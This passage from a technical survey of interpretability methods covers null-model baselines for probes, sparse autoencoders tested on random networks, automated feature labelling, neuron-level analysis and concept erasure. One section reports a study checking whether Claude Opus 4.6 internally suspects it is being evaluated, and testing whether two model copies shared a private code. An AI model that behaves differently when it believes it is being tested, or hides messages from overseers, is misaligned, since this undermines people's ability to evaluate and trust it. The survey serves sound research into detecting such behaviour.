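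Selecting the best of many features requires another adjustment. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looks for the SAE feature whose average strength differs most between two sets of inputs. Among thousands of features, the best one will show a large difference even if the labels are random. The paper therefore repeats the search under each random labelling and compares the observed maximum with the maxima from those searches. Comparing it with the scores of typical features would make almost any best feature look significant.

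*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 null models. The sentiment task used linear probes and 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks, although later layers came closer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The probes had about 900 training sentences for vectors with 768 entries, so they may have been too noisy to reveal a moderate advantage.

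For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the embeddings, and a linear probe can still read it after random layers have processed the embeddings.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's vectors for their names. Here the null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, and passing them through random blocks reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did only slightly better than the random ones, so most of the information about location was already in the embeddings. By the final layers,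 the difference between trained and random blocks was about 25 standard deviations of the null scores. This is very unlikely to be chance, but the number is so high partly because the random networks' scores hardly differ from one another.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Null models are perhaps more important for SAEs than for probes, because an SAE always returns thousands of features, and nobody knows in advance what they should be. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

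- the trained model;
- a model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a trained model that receives a new random vector for every token, so that it cannot recognise any word.

For each of 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on example texts, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens had really activated the feature. The random networks scored close to the trained model, especially in the larger models, while the version that could not recognise words scored near chance. A good average score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

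The features of the trained and random networks did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A feature that is active only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. The largest trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well, whereas in the random networks, features with more varied tokens tended to match their descriptions less well.

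In the largest model before training, one feature was active on the word "trainers" whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or shoes. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* suggests that features like this, which detect a single word, explain the similar scores, since "active on this word" is the easiest kind of description to get right. The thread also quotes a control that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of that model's features also detected single words, such as "span" and "file", and Anthropic's researchers could not make much sense of the others.

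It may seem odd that a random network has interpretable features at all. Heap and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ lists their strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed but their strengths have not, and an SAE can look for the new directions in the output as well as the old ones in the input. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which might preserve this sparse structure or add to it. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both in toy networks and left open which matters more in transformers. Either way, an SAE trained on a random network may describe the text correctly.

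### Random features in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each vector had 100 entries and was a sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200. Some features were active in one vector in 16, others in about one in 300,000. Each of the four types of SAE they tested had 3,200 directions and accounted for 71 per cent of the variance. Three of the types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all among the most frequent.

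The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each vector, recovered 43 per cent of the features. When all the features were equally common, it recovered 99.9 per cent and the other types recovered almost none. So the features could be recovered, at least in that simpler case, and good reconstruction was not evidence that an SAE had recovered them.

For a real model the true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strengths $f_i(h)$, and a decoder, which holds the directions $v_i$. They built three baselines:

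- Frozen Decoder: the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).
- Frozen Encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the directions learn.

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Interpretability again measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a description. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether copying some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan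 but still give French as its language.

These headline scores come from different baselines. The full results for one common type of SAE, trained on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, are less consistent.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
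| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every task. The Frozen Decoder is nearly as good at probing, where guessing would score 0.50, but much worse at editing. The editing score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than that. In layer 19 of the same model, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, including the trained ones, so the close match there is weak evidence that the baselines edit as well as trained SAEs.

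The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which gives the best editing result, is also less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which lets it turn by up to about 37 degrees. It can then equal 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction training selects, so its similarity to a real feature can reach about 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given real feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any starting direction, but this rules out only a close match, not a partial one. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.3, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. Their result therefore doesn't depend entirely on the looser limit, although some learning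 is still possible at 0.95.

"Match" is too strong a word for these results, because the trained SAEs were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 comparisons across two models, and at editing in 20, with only three training runs of each SAE. But Korznikov and colleagues' main conclusion seems right. Someone who reports a probing score of 0.72 as evidence of real features should know that random directions reach 0.69. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

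### Ordinary probes as a baseline

A useful method should do more than beat a random baseline. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE features with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. To build their SAE probe, they selected the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. The ordinary classifiers, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, used the activation vectors of Gemma-2-9B directly.

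Kantamneni and colleagues measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved test results. They picked the best method for each task on separate validation data, as a practitioner would, because choosing the best SAE after seeing the test results would have favoured SAEs. With plenty of data, adding SAE probes made the test results slightly worse.

They then tried four harder conditions in which they expected features that correspond to concepts to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, mislabelled examples and a change in the kind of text. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful benefit in the first three, and they often generalised worse than logistic regression in the fourth. One feature scored 0.99 at identifying the phrase "living room" in English, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. Testing in English alone would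 not have shown that the label "mentions of living rooms" was too broad.

Strengthening the baseline more than halved the share of datasets on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes. The share was 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes could use every token in a text and the ordinary probes only the last one, and 8.7 per cent when both could use every token.

Kantamneni and colleagues do not conclude that the features are unreal. Even the network's true features might give a probe only a small advantage, because logistic regression can already find a useful direction from labels. Their comparison tests whether SAE features are useful for classification, not whether the network represents anything with them.

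### When a difference is informative

A feature of a trained network may be real even if a probe for it also scores well on a random network. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that untrained transformers preserve their input too, so a probe may well recover grammatical number from one. That result would show only that the probe's accuracy on the trained network could have been high without a plural direction. The trained network may still have such a direction and use it to choose the verb, but the evidence for this has to come from elsewhere.

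Subtracting the null score doesn't fully solve this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends measuring how much the trained network adds to the null score, which is sensible for a claim about what training produced. But a layer that only passes on information about grammatical number from the embeddings adds nothing to that score, even if the choice of verb depends entirely on that information.

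The difference is most informative when the probe can't easily get the answer from the words alone. The paper suggests such tasks as a useful contrast, and predicting subject number is one. "The keys next to the counter clearly" and "The counter next to the keys clearly" contain the same words and end in the same word, but the first needs "are" and the second "is". If a probe on the last vector relied only on which words occur, it would give both sentences the same answer and get exactly one of them right. A random network preserves some information about word order, so the null score might be slightly above 50%.

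If the trained network scored 95 per cent on new nouns and 100 random networks with the same embeddings scored between 50 and 60, training would be the obvious explanation. If the random networks scored 93, the difference might still be statistically significant, but there would be little reason to think the trained blocks had worked out the subject's number. Even the larger difference would not show whether the right label is "number of the subject" or "number of the first noun", because the subject is always the first noun in these sentences.

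## Labelling features found without supervision

A researcher chooses a probe's label before training it, but someone has to label SAE features and neurons after training. The usual procedure for labelling them has four steps.

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record how active the feature is at every token.
2. Show the passages where it is most active to a person or a language model, who writes a short label.
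3. Give the label, without the activations, to a simulator (usually a language model), which predicts how active the feature will be at each token of some other passages.
4. Score the label by how well these predictions match the real activations.

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its label, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,700 labels, or 0.6 per cent, scored 0.8 or more.

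### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

Suppose a feature is most active on "farmers", "villagers" and "soldiers", and the labeller writes "plural nouns for people". To score the label, we take five more of the feature's top words, with activations of 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8, and five random words with activations of 0. If a simulator predicts 10 for every plural noun for people and 0 for everything else, its predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the actual activations.

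The same label does much worse on ten words from across the feature's whole range.

| Word | Activation | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|
| farmers | 9 | 10 |
| nurses | 8 | 10 |
| keys | 4 | 0 |
| lamps | 4 | 0 |
| buckets | 4 | 0 |
| news | 3 | 0 |
| physics | 3 | 0 |
| lens | 2 | 0 |
| children | 0 | 10 |
| river | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is now 0.46. The feature seems to detect a final "s" and to be most active when the word refers to people. The top words couldn't have revealed this, because all of them fit the label.

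*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows that the OpenAI score can miss errors in a label. The score used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random. A neuron that is active only on "2000" might be labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5 per cent, so the label almost always gets a perfect score although half of it is wrong.

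Huang and colleagues therefore tested labels for both kinds of error. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with the best scores. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence, to find any that didn't activate the neuron. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the label. Precision is the share of fitting strings that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating strings that fit. In the table above, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/4.

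For the 300 neurons, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. These are bad results for the best 0.6 per cent of labels, though the labels carried some information, since labels paired with random neurons scored zero. The original scores had a correlation of about −0.1 with the new ones, but all 300 original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which left little room for a correlation.

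The last test was causal. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron labelled "years" carries that concept, setting its activation to the value it takes when "college" replaces "2023" should stop the model from answering "2024". Huang and colleagues found little or no such effect for the neurons they tested. Other neurons may carry the same information, so this result is stronger evidence against the claim that the model depends on that one neuron than against the label.

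Averaging scores over many features can hide bad labels. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the usual average counts every feature equally, so a few uninterpretable features that are active very often barely lower it. They explored weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

### One neuron, three datasets

Scoring a label on new passages doesn't help much if they come from the same kind of text as the passages used to write it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took single entries of the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a whole sentence, and read the ten sentences with the highest values for each. For one entry, neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described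 historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have had a convincing label that didn't fit the others.

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, as the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of random sets of sentences. So a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is hardly evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

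Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mostly geometric explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences differ from one dataset to another. In 62 per cent of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap, so many "top" sentences in one dataset had lower activations than the top sentences in another.

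Some meaning carries over between the two datasets. The frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27 per cent of the word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23 per cent in the Wikipedia passages. For 5.9 per cent of the pairs, it did so in the same direction in both, about twice what we would expect if the datasets were unrelated.

### Labels based on outputs

All these labels describe what activates a feature, but a label can also describe how the feature affects the model's output. The simplest way to find such a label is to multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the last activation vector into scores for the next word, and take the words with the highest scores. Another way is to increase the feature's activation and see which words become more likely.

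A feature that is active on "keys" and makes "are" more likely would get the label "plural noun" from its inputs and "plural verb next" from its outputs. Training rewards these two contents equally wherever the model gets its grammar right, and neither label is wrong. The first is useful for detecting plural nouns and the second for changing the verb.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests labels by how well they predict what activates a feature and how well they predict the feature's effect on the output. Output-based labels are often more abstract than input-based ones, and the two together sometimes suggest a meaning that neither suggests alone. Combining the usual input-based method with two output-based methods worked best on both tests.

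A label based on a feature's inputs can also disagree completely with one based on its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in prompts about both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic label based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John. Those inputs make the neuron look like a mix of software and the Bible, although it contributes the same thing to the output in both cases.

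A label based only on a feature's outputs can also miss what the feature responds to. Feature 4:mlp:961 in Pythia-70m promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov set its value by hand, but when the model ran normally, its value tracked the wrong noun.

### Supposed reasoning features

Researchers usually look for "reasoning" features by finding those that are more active on text in which a model writes out its steps than on ordinary text. But text with written-out steps also contains more phrases like "wait" and "let's". In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these phrases alone could explain the activations.

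They start with a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Suppose the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a cue such as "wait", and $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. An SAE of the kind they analyse pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of feature strength. With perpendicular directions, the best it can do is shrink every strength by $\lambda/2$ and set anything smaller to zero. Let $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $k - 1 = 100$. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8. The strengths in the other directions are typically about 0.1, so most of them disappear, and Ma and colleagues' bound implies that at most 5.4 per cent of the energy (squared length) of $g$ survives.

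The argument shows how an SAE could represent the cue but not the reasoning. But it assumes that different pieces of reasoning share no direction except the cue, which is part of what the experiments are meant to test. Ma and colleagues use the argument only as motivation.

The study used two collections of written-out reasoning, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, and web text for comparison. It sampled 1,000 texts from each and cut them to 64 tokens. For each SAE feature, it took the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average for reasoning and the average for web text, divided by the pooled standard deviation. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates. Their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they distinguished the two kinds of text fairly well.

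For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases on which it was most active, and inserted a few of them into the web text. They put three words at the start, scattered them through the text, or used them to replace other words. They also tried two- and three-word phrases, and words with their usual context. If the feature detects reasoning, "wait" in the middle of a product description shouldn't activate it. These are the averages over the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset.

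| Effect of the cue words on activation | Cohen's $d$ | Share of candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18 |
| Negligible | under 0.2, or not significant | 26 |

Ma and colleagues' main finding is that cue words activated 45 to 90 per cent of the candidate features, depending on the combination. This range includes small effects, and they classified each feature by the insertion method that worked best, which makes an effect easier to find. Large effects alone ranged from 23 to 66 per cent, so for many features three words still produce much of the activation that a page of reasoning does.

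They then searched for counterexamples to the candidates that cue words hadn't affected, testing up to 20 per combination and 248 in all. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to suggest what each feature detected and write two kinds of test. The first was text without reasoning that fitted the suggestion, such as a complaint about a coffee machine that opens like a chain of thought. It was a counterexample if the feature reached at least half of its highest activation on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature. It was a counterexample if the activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three counterexamples of each kind.

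None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the model classified 236 of them as something else with high confidence. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of "We are given".

Contrast alone doesn't seem to justify the label "reasoning", but that doesn't settle whether models lack reasoning features. Ma and colleagues' criteria are strict. Even a feature for plural nouns might fail them if a language model had ten rounds to find counterexamples such as "news" or "children". Running the same search on a few features with undisputed labels would show how strict the criteria are. Ma and colleagues also say that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that a single feature could respond to both the phrases and some of the reasoning.

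### Are neurons good units after all?

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed impossible to label, given their mixed responses. In the one-layer model that Anthropic (2023) studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Several results from 2026 suggest that this view of neurons was too pessimistic.

The newer results concern neurons in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each position separately. An MLP neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activation vector. BERT's neuron 221 was an entry of the activation vector itself, so its three meanings don't directly contradict the newer results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the activation vectors passed between layers but not in MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere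 would cause too much interference.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately and calls each side a "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many responses that seemed unrelated to a pole's main job turned out to be offshoots of it. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

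These numbers depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says, and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages. The history of the "diy" neuron explains how its responses are related, but a label that covers all of them still has to join alternatives with "or".

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested labels more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like Cammarata, they work at the interpretability company Goodfire. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy because, as Huang and colleagues noted, random text rarely contains near misses. Two other tests are harder. In one, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values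 simulated from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. In the other, the researchers could use descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The descriptions cover only strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent. To justify this, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's expert layers, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. If the model hardly uses weak activations, a label that ignores them is still nearly as good. By this standard, Huang and colleagues' tests were too harsh, because they counted any activation above zero.

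Shone and Dunlap, who work at Anthropic, instead measured what neurons add to the output. They used the J-lens, a linear map that translates a vector from a middle layer into words. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This measure would not count a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens averages over some very noisy positions, which corrupts the result.

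The labels also have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their labels and outputs, without training anything, and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, not that they are a better one. Even if every neuron's label were right, there may be too many neurons to read for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent,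 but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

### Describing a whole activation vector in words

Another approach skips the features and has a language model describe the activation vector directly. Some of these models, called "activation oracles", answer questions about a vector, such as what language the text that produced it is in. Researchers train them on vectors and questions with known answers.

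Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train models to describe activations without known correct descriptions. They make two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector in place of a token and writes a description. The second predicts the vector from the description alone. They first train both copies on summaries of text, then reward them for accurate reconstruction. The reconstructed vectors explain about 30 to 40% of the variance after the training on summaries, and 60 to 80% at the end.

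This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and many contain invented details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several checks.

- They compared claims about the input with the input itself. Claims about its theme were right more often than claims about details.
- They counted how often a claim recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Recurring claims were more likely to be true.
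- They deleted single claims and rebuilt the vector. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.
- They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two copies probably weren't using a private code.

Reconstruction improved throughout training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a true description, much as it did not guarantee that an SAE had found the true features.

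The first copy is also a very powerful probe. It can generate a plausible context from a few clues, and that context may contain more than the network had computed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this problem is worse with an oracle, because the question gives it something to build an answer around. When they asked one of their oracles about a prompt on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could also shift an oracle's scores by about 10 per cent.

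The checks against the input don't cover the most interesting claims, which are about what the model has inferred but not written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. They couldn't observe this directly, so they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, which should make the model less suspicious. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions became less common or stayed the same in all eleven, although some of the differences were within the noise.

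They also examined 50 ordinary coding conversations, where the model had no reason to suspect a test. The descriptions of two of them suggested that the model did suspect one, but both conversations were about designing evaluations, so "the text is about evaluations" was probably a better label than "the model thinks this is an evaluation".

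## Testing whether the network uses the information

Even if we correctly describe what an activation vector contains, the network may not use that information. Transformers preserve their input, so the vectors contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural even if later layers don't use it. To test for use, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes.

### Properties that the task didn't need

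In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a particular property was useless. They started from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the network has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only the 102,452 training pairs in which both sentences had a singular subject, so the subject's number was always the same and couldn't help the network choose an answer. They made a similar version with only past-tense verbs and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of the full dataset.

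They then trained probes on the networks' sentence vectors, using sentences with both values of each property. These are the results for an LSTM that reads in both directions and averages its states. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training data (%) | Probe accuracy, property held fixed in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
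| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors started out random, accuracy on subject number fell to 68.5 per cent with ordinary data and 69.1 per cent with only singular subjects. Both figures are still well above chance, and it still made almost no difference whether the task could have used subject number.

The control was imperfect because the sorting rules differed from the original probing labels about 12 per cent of the time. Some plural subjects probably remained in the "singular" data, but that seems unlikely to explain such similar scores.

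### Deleting a direction

If a network relies on a property, removing the property should make its output worse. To delete a direction $w$ of length 1 from an activation vector $h$, subtract the projection:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

For the earlier $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, this gives $h' = (1.44, -1.08)$, whose projection onto $w$ is zero.

Deleting one direction often doesn't remove all the information about a property. For example, the earlier network stores plurality along (1, 0) and "concerns people" along (0.6, 0.8), so a good probe for plurality reads along (1, −0.75). Suppose the strengths of the two properties, $p$ and $q$, are each 1 or −1 independently. Deleting the probe's direction leaves only the component along (0.6, 0.8), which is $0.6p + q$. This still depends on $p$, and a new probe can get plurality right in three cases out of four.

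*Null It Out* (2020) therefore repeats the procedure, each time training a new probe on what is left and deleting its direction, until no linear probe does much better than guessing. This method is called iterative null-space projection (INLP). In the example, the second deletion leaves nothing, so "concerns people" is deleted too.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact solution. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. The "if" part holds for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. A classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average vector, so if all the averages are the same, the classifier does no better than if it received that average vector every time.

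For a property with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations (assumed invertible). The edit is then

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

It measures the property along one direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and subtracts it along another, $\delta$. In the example, it measures $p$ along (1, −0.75), subtracts $p$ times (1, 0), and leaves "concerns people" unchanged. Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

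Mean projection is a simpler alternative that deletes $\delta$ with the ordinary projection formula. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such deletion hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed each property from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The input included the words BERT was predicting, and its accuracy before any removal was 94 per cent.

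| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label), % | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
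| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could easily find the starts and ends of phrases, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, removing it lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than random removal did.

Elazar and colleagues conclude more generally that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance, because the rank correlation across the six properties was close to zero. This result seems to depend on the measure. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy partly because always guessing "not a name" is right 86 per cent of the time. If we subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common label from each property's probe accuracy, the rank correlation with the drop in word accuracy becomes 0.77. Six properties are too few for either correlation to be strong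 evidence. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can decode a property the network doesn't use.

A second control checks whether the removal destroyed anything besides the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy returned to 97 per cent for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 74 per cent for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels must have destroyed other information. The recovery looks slightly better than it is, because similar retraining adds 3 to 4 points even without removal.

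### Replications with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Their results for the 45 parts of speech differ sharply from the original ones.

| Method | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
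| INLP, original study | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| INLP, replication | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

BERT's vectors have 768 entries. After 765 deletions, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so the low accuracy was no longer evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The two gentler methods do provide evidence that it does, but with an estimated drop of 23 to 29 points instead of 82. These numbers come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results from repeated runs.

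The random control matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change, so some of the extra damage from mean projection and LEACE may come from their larger edits. In the version with hidden words, vectors kept an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals after random removal, but only 0.78 after mean projection and 0.86 after LEACE.

The removal method also affects where in the network a property seems to matter. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and the paper's new method did the most at layer 11.

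### How deletion can mislead

Even an exact linear erasure can leave usable information. Suppose that after erasure, the projections of four plural subjects are 1, 1, 1 and −3, and those of four singular subjects are all 0. Both averages are zero, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But the rule "plural if above 0.5" classifies seven of the eight subjects correctly, and a later layer with a threshold could use it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. Here the AUROC is 0.75, and chance is 0.5.

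Later layers can also make up for what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers presumably recovered the information from nonlinear traces or from other words. So if an edit at one layer has a small effect, that doesn't show that the network doesn't need the property.

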